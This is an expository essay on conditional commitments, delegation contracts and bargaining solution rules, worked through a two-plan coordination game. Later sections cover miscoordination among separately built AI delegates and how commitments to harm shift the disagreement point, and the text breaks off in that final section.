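# Choosing among efficient outcomes with conditional commitments, and commitments used as threats

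## What observable commitments make possible, and the choice they leave open

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as her own. Each player picks a strategy, and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much she values the result. In a pair such as (4, 0), player 1's payoff comes first.

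A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. It is stable, but its outcome can still be poor, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to be cooperative or aggressive. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer (3, 3). The outcome (3, 3) is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The efficient frontier is the set of payoffs from all such outcomes.

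Players who can bind themselves before play begins can often do better than this. How much better depends on who can see the commitment and whether it can be conditional on the other side's commitment.

### Binding oneself through a delegate

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 and again in 1960 that giving up options can be an advantage, since the other side has to adapt to whatever a player can no longer change. One way for a player to give up options is to hand the decision to somebody else under a contract. She is then the principal, and the person or program that plays on her behalf is the delegate.

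*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small bargaining example. Player 1 makes a low or high offer, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. An accepted low offer gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, an accepted high offer gives them $1 and $5, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If player 2 plays in person, she will accept a low offer because $1 is better than nothing. Player 1 knows this and offers low. But suppose player 2 first hires a delegate whose contract pays him only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. Player 1 reads the contract, sees that a low offer will be rejected, and offers high. Player 2 then gets $5 minus the cost of hiring the delegate, so hiring him is worthwhile if it costs less than $4.

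All of this depends on player 1 being able to read the contract before play and trust that it binds the delegate. Koçkesen and Ok cite a 1991 result by the economist Michael Katz: if nobody outside can observe the contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them. (Their own paper shows that some of the effect survives in games where players move in turn, provided the other side can see that it faces a delegate.) Renegotiation can also undermine the commitment. Once player 1 has made a low offer, player 2 and her delegate would both gain by dropping the tough contract and sharing the dollar, and a player 1 who expects this will offer low after all. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, therefore takes observability to mean both that everyone knows what the contracts contain and that everyone is sure no secret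 renegotiation takes place. He thinks this is a strong requirement in many settings, since meeting it usually means holding two parties to a contract that both want to drop.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

The tough contract reacts to an offer that player 1 has already made. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, also trace the general idea to Schelling, who wrote that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice". Conditional commitments are harder to use when both sides move at once and each wants its choice to depend on the other's. Bastianello and Ismail give the example of two people planning a holiday. The first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays home. No combination of going and staying fits both promises. If instead each promises to do whatever the other does, both going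 and both staying home fit, and the promises do not determine which happens.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, have a commercial version of the same trouble. Two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. Their remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment and never on the action that results from it. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the rival's posted price. Two advertisements that post $500 and undercut the posted figure by $50 produce a selling price of $450 in both shops, and the circle is gone. This is the sense in which a conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a way that depends on what the other side has committed to. (Bastianello and Ismail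 take another route. They let promises refer to actions and give both players the worst payoff in the game whenever the promises fail to agree on an outcome.)

Kalai and colleagues show a conditional commitment at work in a divorce. The spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may appear in person or hire a lawyer of a known type. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate when they face another flexible lawyer and are aggressive towards anyone else. With the illustrative payoffs from above, the possible results are these:

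| Player 1's choice | Player 2: flexible lawyer | Player 2: tough lawyer | Player 2: cooperates in person | Player 2: aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tough lawyer | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cooperates in person | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Aggressive in person | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

In every column, the flexible lawyer gives player 1 a payoff at least as high as any other lawyer would. The same holds for player 2, so two flexible lawyers are an equilibrium, and the spouses get (3, 3) from a game they play only once. The agreement holds because a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer in the hope of getting 4 makes the opposing lawyer aggressive and gets 1.

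### How much conditional commitments can support

The divorce example is easy because a single pair of actions gives both spouses what they want. Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result, which uses the concept of a security level. A player's security level is the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to when she knows his strategy and replies as well as she can. For player 1, it is the minimum, over player 2's strategies, of the maximum payoff player 1 can get against each one. Strategies include mixed ones, in which a player randomises.

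Their theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many strategies. For each such game, there is a single menu of commitments that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoff pair that gives both at least their security levels. Feasible pairs include averages that the players reach by lottery. Commitment is voluntary, because the menu always includes the option of playing the original game. If a player takes that option, the other player's device cannot respond to the strategy she picks. No equilibrium can therefore give a player less than her security level, since she could do better by declining to commit and playing her best reply.

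The name "folk theorem" comes from the study of repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier draft of the same work by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, notes that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain exactly this set of payoffs, because each can punish the other's actions in later meetings. Conditional commitments put the punishment into the contract, so the players need to meet only once.

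Kalai and colleagues use a game called fight-or-relinquish to show why the general case is harder than the divorce. If both players fight, they get 2 each. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, both get nothing. Fighting is better whatever the other does, so (2, 2) is the only equilibrium without commitments, and 2 is also each player's security level. No single pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but a lottery over pairs can. With lotteries, the feasible payoffs that give each player at least 2 form a triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). The theorem covers every point in this triangle, including (5, 5), which the players reach by tossing a fair coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes.

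The lottery has to be joint. If the players randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, and their best equal payoff is 3⅛ each, when each relinquishes with probability ⅜. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for a close variant of this game under an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's.

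Kalai and colleagues describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and their main model assumes that both players know the game and see each other's devices perfectly. The theorem therefore guarantees little about practice, but it does show that any two players who can commit in this way can, in principle, reach an efficient outcome.

### One outcome for each set of contracts

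An older result, in *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990; final version 1991), appears to go further. The paper considers principals who hire delegates under contracts that everybody knows, and shows that every efficient outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. (Subgame perfection is a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that rules out threats a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.) Kalai and colleagues later described the theorem more narrowly, as covering outcomes without lotteries that improve on some equilibrium of the original game.

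The claim of uniqueness covers every efficient outcome, but a single game cannot have two different outcomes each as its only equilibrium. Something must therefore change from one outcome to the next. In a game with delegates, this can be the contracts the principals have signed or the contracts the rules allow them to sign.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) gives an example in which a contract determines the outcome. Two players want to meet, and player 1 moves first. Meeting at player 1's favourite place gives payoffs of (2, 1), meeting at player 2's gives (1, 2), and failing to meet gives both nothing. If they play in person, player 1 goes to her favourite place and player 2 follows. If only player 2 can hire a delegate, under a visible contract that nobody can renegotiate, she has him go to her favourite place whatever player 1 does,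 and (1, 2) becomes the only equilibrium outcome. A contract sending the delegate to the other place would have produced (2, 1) just as surely, but player 2 gets to choose between them because only she can commit.

The range of permitted contracts can have the same effect. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, discuss two competing firms whose owners hire managers to set output. If owners may tie a manager's pay only to his own firm's revenue and costs, there is one equilibrium. If they may also tie it to the rival's profit, every outcome that gives both sides at least their security levels can be an equilibrium. Polo and Tedeschi think such multiplicity is endemic to delegation games because an equilibrium restricts the contracts only near the outcome it supports. The principals are free to choose what the contracts prescribe further away, and they can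 use that freedom to support almost any outcome, efficient or not.

How widely the result applies also depends on the kind of contract. According to Merzoni, Fershtman and colleagues used target contracts, in which the delegate's pay depends on the principal's payoff but stops changing once that payoff reaches a target. A delegate at the target has no reason to seek more at the other side's expense, but he also has no reason to prefer one action over many others that pay him the same. Merzoni argues that the result would therefore fail where principals have to motivate delegates whose effort they cannot see. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, obtained a folk theorem that holds even when effort is hidden, by letting the contracts depend on one another.

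None of this determines which efficient outcome two principals should choose when both can commit. If each efficient outcome has contracts that would produce it, choosing an outcome amounts to choosing which contracts to sign, and the principals' interests conflict over the contracts just as they did over the outcomes.

### The two-plan game

In one example of this difficulty, two players each choose plan X or plan Y, and they gain only if they choose the same one.

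| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | (8, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 chooses Y | (0, 0) | (2, 5) |

Player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y, but both do better under either plan than under a mismatch. A joint lottery that picks X with probability p gives player 1 an expected 2 + 6p and player 2 an expected 5 − 3p. Eliminating p gives the efficient frontier, the straight line u2 = 6 − 0.5·u1 from (8, 2) to (2, 5), where u1 and u2 are the two players' payoffs. Along this line, player 2 gains 1 unit for every 2 units player 1 gives up.

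If player 2 chooses X with probability q, player 1 can get 8q by choosing X or 2(1 − q) by choosing Y. Player 2 minimizes player 1's best payoff by making these equal, at q = 0.2, so player 1's security level is 1.6. Player 2's security level is 10/7, or about 1.43, which player 2 gets from either plan when player 1 chooses X with probability 5/7. Both players get at least 2 everywhere on the frontier, so the commitment folk theorem covers all of it.

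Conditional commitments can also support inefficient outcomes. The full set of supportable payoffs is a five-sided area with corners at (1.6, 1.43), (1.6, 4), (2, 5), (8, 2) and (5.71, 1.43), and only the edge from (2, 5) to (8, 2) is efficient. For example, the players can reach (2, 2), which is inside the area, with a lottery that picks X one time in six, Y one time in three, and a deliberate mismatch half the time. Once both players have committed to such a contract, neither can gain by backing out alone, though it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it.

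The players can run the efficient lotteries without an outside referee. For a similar game, Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope along with the contract. Here, the contract could prescribe X if the numbers match and Y if they differ. If either player picks her number at random, the odds are even no matter what the other has written, and the expected payoffs are (5, 3.5). For odds of seven to three, each could write a whole number from 1 to 10, and the contract could prescribe X for seven of the possible last digits of the sum and Y for the other three, which gives (6.2, 2.9).

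The players can therefore reach any point on the line, but player 1 might reasonably bring a contract for X and player 2 a contract for the even lottery. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination" because there are so many of them. They compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one, and they expect talking beforehand to solve the problem in most cases. That seems right when buyer and seller mainly want a deal, but less obviously right when each side hopes the other will give way. In the devices used for their proof, players who name different lotteries drop to fall-back strategies that hold each other to the security level. In the two-plan game, this means a mismatch about 63 per cent of the time and expected payoffs of (1.6, 1.43), which are worse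 for both players than either plan. To avoid this, the players need a shared selection rule, in addition to the equilibrium conditions, for picking one point on the frontier.

A different worry is that the fall-back strategies make (8, 2) stable in the same way as (5, 3.5), since a player who deviates from either gets no more than her security level. If player 1's delegate will agree to X and meets every other proposal with the punishing mixture, player 2 gets 2 by accepting and at most 1.43 by refusing, so she accepts. In fight-or-relinquish, the corner (8, 2) is harsher still, because player 2 gets exactly what she would have had without any commitments and player 1 takes the entire gain. Whether such a punishment protects a fair agreement or amounts to extortion depends on what it enforces and on what the players could have expected without it. Player 2 can object that she got 2 when 3.5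 was available, and the fact that the outcome is an equilibrium does not answer her objection.

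## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Two players can agree on a selection rule and accept whatever point it gives, instead of arguing over points on the frontier one by one. The rule uses the set of payoff pairs the players could reach together and the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree. In the two-plan game, the simplest assumption is that the players mismatch if they don't agree. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), although the players could dispute that too.

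To write a rule into their contracts, the players would record the payoff table, the disagreement point, the rule, a tie-breaker and a way of drawing the lottery. Each delegate would compare the two contracts, carry out the rule if the entries match, and play the fall-back strategy if they differ. If the rule picks X two times in three, each side could submit a sealed number from 1 to 3, and the delegates would choose Y if the sum is divisible by 3 and X otherwise.

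Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a selection rule can be read as a prediction of how rational bargainers will settle or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make. Somebody writing a contract needs a recommendation, so the rule should be judged by whether both sides could accept it.

### Four rules and their results

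The Nash rule maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He counted a lottery as a fair bargain even if only one player ends up gaining from it. In the two-plan game, the product is u1(6 − 0.5·u1), which is highest at u1 = 6.

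The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain she could get. In the two-plan game, the best payoffs are 8 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, and the rule gives each player two thirds of her best payoff. The egalitarian rule gives both players the same gain and makes it as large as possible. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs.

In the table below, d1 and d2 are the disagreement payoffs, and b1 and b2 are the highest payoffs the players can each get from an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement.

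| Rule | Which efficient pair it picks | Chance of X | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest u1 + u2 | 1 | (8, 2) |
| Nash | The largest (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2) | 2/3 | (6, 3) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (u1 − d1)/(b1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(b2 − d2) | 5/9 | (5.33, 3.33) |
| Egalitarian | u1 − d1 = u2 − d2 | 1/3 | (4, 4) |

Player 1 ranks the rules in the order the table lists them, and player 2 ranks them in reverse. This would happen with any rules that pick different efficient points, because on the frontier whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. If the players know the game when they choose the rule, they will disagree about the rule just as they would have disagreed about the outcome.

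The two players may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which role each will have in a game like this one. Suppose each thinks she is equally likely to have either role, and the table's payoffs for a role would be the same whichever player had it. Then each expects 5 from the utilitarian rule, 4.5 from Nash, 4.33 from Kalai-Smorodinsky and 4 from the egalitarian rule, so both rank the rules in the same order. But a player who suspects that she will usually have player 2's role has a reason to hold out for the egalitarian rule.

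### What each rule satisfies and gives up

Theorists usually defend a selection rule by its axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have in every bargaining problem. Nash proposed four:

- Efficiency: the agreement is always on the efficient frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
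- Contraction independence: if the players would choose some agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. (Many writers call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four. The two-plan game illustrates the proof. If we double player 2's payoffs, X gives (8, 4) and Y gives (2, 10), and every pair on the frontier adds up to 12. Suppose first that the players could divide 12 units in any way they liked. That problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require (6, 6). The real frontier is only part of this larger one, but it still contains (6, 6), so contraction independence requires (6, 6) there too. By scale invariance, we can then halve player 2's payoffs to get the agreement in the original game, which is (6, 3).

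The disputed step is contraction independence. In the imaginary problem, each player could get at most 12. In the real one, player 1 can get at most 8 and player 2 at most 10, but the Nash rule ignores this difference. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept the other three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a player not end up worse off when new options appear and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same. These four axioms also lead to a single rule.

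The Nash rule fails this test. Suppose the players find a better version of plan X that pays (8, 2.9) instead of (8, 2). Every point on the old frontier between the two plans now has an alternative that is better for both players. But the Nash rule now picks the new plan X with probability 1, and player 2's payoff drops from 3 to 2.9. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to about (5.85, 3.65), which raises both players' payoffs.

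But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has a similar weakness. Suppose instead that the players discover a third plan paying (10, 1), which lies on the same straight line as X and Y. Player 1's best payoff rises to 10, and the rule's result moves from (5.33, 3.33) to (6, 3). Player 2 loses because of an option that the players may never use, and player 1 has a reason to look for extreme options. The Nash and egalitarian results don't change. This example shows that better options can hurt a player under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, although *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the rules under which they never do. Kıbrıs attributes that property, strong monotonicity, to the egalitarian rule.

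The egalitarian rule gives up scale invariance in exchange, and it can also be inefficient. If player 2's payoffs were five times as large, X would give (8, 10) and Y would give (2, 25), and no lottery between them could equalise the payoffs. The rule in its strict form then gives each player 8 and wastes 2 units that player 2 could have had. (Stastny and colleagues avoid this by considering only efficient outcomes and picking the one with the largest smaller gain.)

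The utilitarian rule also depends on the units, and it can greatly disadvantage one player. With the third plan available, it selects (10, 1), which halves player 2's payoff. The rule does not depend on the disagreement point, so without an extra restriction it can select an agreement that one player would refuse.

| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
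| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a fair tie-breaker |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

Symmetry is the only axiom all four rules share, and even that is open to argument. Nash justified it by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version for bargainers of unequal power, which maximises the product of the gains after raising player 1's gain to the power w and player 2's to the power 1 − w. In the two-plan game this gives (12w, 6 − 6w) for any w from 1/6 to 2/3. A weight of 1/3 gives the egalitarian result, 4/9 the Kalai-Smorodinsky result and 2/3 the utilitarian one. Players who argue about weights can therefore justify any point on the frontier,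 so they still have to agree on which one to choose.

### What the players have to know

In Nash's theory, payoff numbers represent a player's choices among lotteries. Player 2's payoffs of 2 for X, 5 for Y and 0 for a mismatch mean that she is indifferent between X for certain and a 40 per cent chance of Y with a mismatch otherwise. Payoffs of 4, 10 and 0 would describe the same preferences. The numbers show how strongly she prefers Y to X relative to a mismatch, but not whether she cares more about the outcome than player 1 does.

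Doubling player 2's scale is therefore a good test of whether a rule relies on comparing the two players. The Nash rule still picks X with probability 2/3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still picks it with probability 5/9. Under the egalitarian rule, the probability of X rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The utilitarian rule becomes indifferent between all the efficient lotteries, since the two players' payoffs add up to 12 in each, and any further increase in player 2's scale makes it pick Y.

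Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attributes this division to two conceptions of payoffs. Payoffs may only record each person's preferences, in which case adding or equating them makes no sense, or they may measure something both people have, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need the second conception. Shapley (1967) points out in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that even then, people may compare utilities to maximise the total or to share it fairly, and the two aims can conflict.

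Money sometimes makes this easier. If both players value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, the Nash and egalitarian rules both give them equal profits, while the utilitarian rule allows any efficient division. The two-plan game has no such payments, so the players would have to find a common unit some other way.

The Nash rule implies a rate of exchange between the players' payoffs, which it takes from the frontier. At the doubled scale, the Nash and egalitarian rules both pick the 2/3 lottery, and the utilitarian rule permits it. Rachmilevitch credits the economist John Harsanyi with proving that a scale on which the three rules agree exists more generally. In the two-plan game, this scale treats one unit of player 2's payoff as equal to two of player 1's, because the available lotteries trade one for the other at that rate. The rate doesn't measure whether player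 2 needs her unit twice as much, so it will not satisfy a player who thinks need should matter.

All four rules also give the players reasons to lie. If player 2 convinces everyone that X is worth nothing to her, the Nash rule picks X only one time in three, and her true payoff rises from 3 to 4. Under the egalitarian rule, she gains by understating her payoffs, and reporting half their actual values raises her true payoff from 4 to 4.8. Under the utilitarian rule, she gains by exaggerating, and reporting triple the actual values gets her plan Y and a true payoff of 5. Scale invariance removes the reason to lie about scale, but a player may still have reason to lie about how she ranks gambles.

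Kıbrıs gives an example of the same problem, in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1 and the candidate wants a high one. If both sides are neutral towards risk, the Nash rule gives a tariff of ½. If the candidate appears risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to ⅓, or to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Each side therefore does best under the Nash rule by acting as if it were neutral towards risk, whatever its real attitude. A contract that applies either rule to unverified reports will partly reward players for appearing less averse to risk.

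### Narrowing the choice of rule

The players may be able to exclude some outcomes without agreeing on a rule. Stastny and colleagues suggest asking whether any impartial measure of welfare would favour an outcome. A measure is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs makes no difference, so it must rate (2, 5) the same as (5, 2). But the even lottery gives (5, 3.5), which is better than (5, 2) on any measure that counts player 2's payoff. So no impartial measure picks plan Y with certainty. The same reasoning excludes every efficient point that gives player 1 less than 4, leaving the stretch from the egalitarian result to the utilitarian one. This test is useful, but it again assumes that the units are comparable. If player 2's payoffs are tripled, the utilitarian rule, which is impartial, picks Y.

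Rachmilevitch narrows the range for two players with a compromise among three rules that compare utilities: the utilitarian rule, the egalitarian rule and an equal-loss rule, under which both players fall short of their best payoffs by the same amount. He requires that each player get at least as much as she would under whichever of the three is worst for her. If a player complains about such an agreement, the other can answer that one of these respectable rules would have given her no more. He proves that a continuous and scale-invariant rule meets this condition in every problem if and only if it never gives a player less than the worse, for her, of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results. In the two-plan game this leaves only the lotteries that pick X with a probability between 5/9 and 2/3.

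Not everyone would accept these conditions. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues that a rational bargaining solution should never make randomising between actions strictly better or strictly worse, and that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both fail this test. He favours the relative utilitarian rule, which rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. X totals 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and Y totals 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the rule picks X. Player 1 can therefore defend (8, 2) with a rule that does not depend on the original units.

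The players could also use a procedure to choose a rule. Kıbrıs describes a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each player announces a rule. If the two rules conflict, the players discard all outcomes that would give either of them more than her own rule did, apply both rules to what is left, and repeat. Suppose player 1 announces the Nash rule and player 2 announces Kalai-Smorodinsky. Player 1's claim stays at 6. Player 2's claim falls from 3.33 to 3.16 to 3.08 and approaches 3, because each round lowers her best available payoff and her rule depends on that payoff. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce the Nash rule. But it would be odd for player 2 to find this persuasive, because discarding outcomes in this way favours a rule that satisfies contraction independence, the axiom that defenders of Kalai-Smorodinsky reject.

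### Conventions and focal points

People often coordinate without agreeing on what is fair. Schelling described focal points, which are outcomes that stand out so clearly that each person expects the other to expect them. Symmetry can create a focal point. If X paid (8, 2) and Y paid (2, 8), tossing a fair coin would be an obvious choice, and Stastny and colleagues note that in symmetric games it is the best choice under every impartial measure of welfare. In the two-plan game a coin toss gives (5, 3.5), which none of the four rules picks. It may still be the first proposal, and its simplicity is an advantage if the players have little time to talk.

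Experiments suggest that focal points are weaker when payoffs are unequal. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to coordinate on one of several options, some of which had more noticeable labels. When the players' payoffs were equal, people often coordinated on the noticeable label. Even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs made the labels much less effective, and people often failed to coordinate.

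Higher stakes do not seem to solve this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes increased coordination on the noticeable label in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones. In the asymmetric games, coordination stayed close to the rate expected in the mixed equilibrium, where each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent between their options. In the two-plan game, the mixed equilibrium has the same strategies as the fall-back punishments, so the players would match only about 37 per cent of the time.

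These findings probably make the outlook for contracts seem worse than it is. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers often use one-shot games in which people choose simultaneously and with little communication. They also tend to vary the labels rather than the payoffs, since people may choose an equal or efficient outcome simply because they like it. But two principals negotiating a contract can talk for as long as they want. The experiments are more relevant to principals who write their contracts separately and hope the other side has found the same rule obvious.

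### Delegates that different people build

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, worries about AI systems that are designed separately. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats AI developers as principals and the systems they deploy as their delegates. Two developers might each train a system to bargain fairly by some reasonable standard. But the systems may learn strategies from different equilibria, and can then do very badly against each other, even though each does well against copies of itself.

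Clifton's second concern is that delegates may have different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. His example is a threat. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. She gives in only if she thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the threatener is really committed. If the threatener puts this chance at 50 per cent and assumes that she does too, but she puts it at 30 per cent, a committed threatener will make the threat, she will refuse, and the threat will be carried out. This particular mistake cannot occur if they share a common prior.

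Stastny, Clifton and colleagues tested the concern about rules by training simple agents separately and then pairing them. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. The researchers also used two games with several efficient outcomes. In the simpler one, the payoffs were (4, 1) or (2, 2) for matching choices and nothing for a mismatch. In these two games, performance fell slightly when both agents had learned to maximise the same measure of welfare, and sharply when they had learned to maximise different ones. In the more complex game, some agents treated the other's attempt to follow a different impartial standard as cheating and punished it.

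As a remedy, they tried giving each agent a list of acceptable measures of welfare. The agent switches to another measure on its list when it detects that its partner is following a different standard, and it punishes only actual cheating. Two such agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the two-plan game, a delegate for player 1 that accepts all four rules gets 4 against a delegate that accepts only the egalitarian rule. This gives player 2 a reason to send the stubborn delegate, and player 1 a reason to shorten her own delegate's list too.

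Some readers of Clifton's post replied that choosing equilibria and priors is only part of the more general problem of not knowing who one's partner is. They argued that principals who can coordinate well enough to give their delegates matching rules and priors could also deploy a single joint delegate, leaving nobody to miscoordinate with. This would be a strong objection if it were always possible, but principals may have good reasons to keep separate delegates, and they may be able to agree on a few important points without agreeing on everything. Clifton suggests that they could agree on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters and on a standard for judging how well different beliefs fit the evidence both sides can see.

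Sharing evidence may not be enough to make the beliefs agree. Another post by Clifton, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, discusses cases in which several models of another agent fit the data, so observers can't tell from its behaviour which model is right. Two careful observers could then agree on everything player 2 has done and still disagree about how much she values X.

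### Committing early to a rule and a model

One proposal tries to handle differing rules and differing beliefs together. Each agent commits early that, when it meets a bargaining partner, the two will use some protocol to agree on a model of the world, then apply an agreed solution concept, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, to that model.

The main attraction of committing to a rule is that an agent can do so before it knows much. A commitment to plan X might turn out badly if the agent was wrong about the payoffs, but a commitment to apply the Nash rule to the best model available at the time adjusts to whatever the agents learn, so they can keep thinking and gathering evidence without renegotiating the rule. If both have made the same commitment and arrive at the same model, they can calculate the outcome.

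Each of those conditions can fail. Suppose the delegates in the two-plan game have both committed to the Nash rule, but player 1's delegate estimates that X is worth 2 to player 2, while player 2's delegate estimates that it is worth 1. Player 1's delegate calculates a 67 per cent chance of X, and player 2's delegate calculates a 46 per cent chance. Their instructions do not match, even though both are honest and agree about the rule.

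In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) studies how agents might settle on a common model. He simulated a version of Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. If both act on their own estimates, a quarter of the games end with neither giving way. They can instead report their estimates, average them, and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the averaged game. Since an agent could gain by distorting its report, each refuses to continue if the two reports are too far apart. These refusals discourage large lies but sometimes prevent the agents from agreeing on a model.

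Better verification would reduce this loss, because agents that can inspect one another have less reason to treat a surprising report as a lie. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier work on conditional commitments had neglected private information, and they let players disclose theirs conditionally too. But even a fully shared model can be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents who underestimate the chance of a false alarm about a nuclear launch and so put their weapons on sensitive triggers.

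The proposal also depends on the players agreeing on a solution concept, and small differences can matter. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about agents that hurry to bind themselves before others do, describes two AIs that each decide to punish bullying. One counts demanding more than the Nash result as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky result. In the two-plan game, player 1 might ask for 6, which is fair by the Nash rule, and player 2 for 3.33, which is fair by Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each would then see the other as a bully and punish her. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also warns that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split the gains.

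An early commitment should therefore cover the case where the players favour different rules. For instance, both contracts could let each player nominate one of the four rules, then use a fair coin toss to choose between the nominations. Player 1 would nominate the utilitarian rule and player 2 the egalitarian one, for expected payoffs of (6, 3). This avoids a mismatch without requiring either player to change her mind about fairness. The players would still have to bargain over which rules to permit, because player 2 would like to add a rule that always picks Y. Nominating that rule would change the expected payoffs to (5, 3.5).

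How much the choice of rule matters depends on which rules the players have already excluded. If only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules remain, player 1's payoff differs by 0.67 between them and player 2's by 0.33, while a mismatch would lower their payoffs by at least 5.33 and 3, respectively. Both players then have good reason to accept either rule, although each would still prefer the other to give way.

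## Settling what happens if there is no agreement

The results so far for the two-plan game are based on the assumption that players who don't agree mismatch and get (0, 0). But a player may be able to change that outcome, for example by committing to harm the other side if they don't agree. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so under these rules such a commitment can change what the players agree to, even though nobody is harmed when they agree.

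*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that theorists commonly rescale payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). This simplifies the formulas but makes it easy to overlook that the players may have chosen the point themselves.

### How a commitment to harm moves the agreement

Suppose the disagreement payoffs in the two-plan game are d1 for player 1 and d2 for player 2. The Nash rule then maximises (u1 − d1)(6 − 0.5·u1 − d2) along the frontier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

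u1 = 6 − d2 + 0.5·d1

as long as this lies between 2 and 8, the ends of the frontier. Player 2 gets the matching payoff, u2 = 3 + 0.5·d2 − 0.25·d1. Every unit that player 2 would lose in a failure is worth a full unit to player 1 in the agreement, and every unit that player 1 would lose costs her only half a unit.

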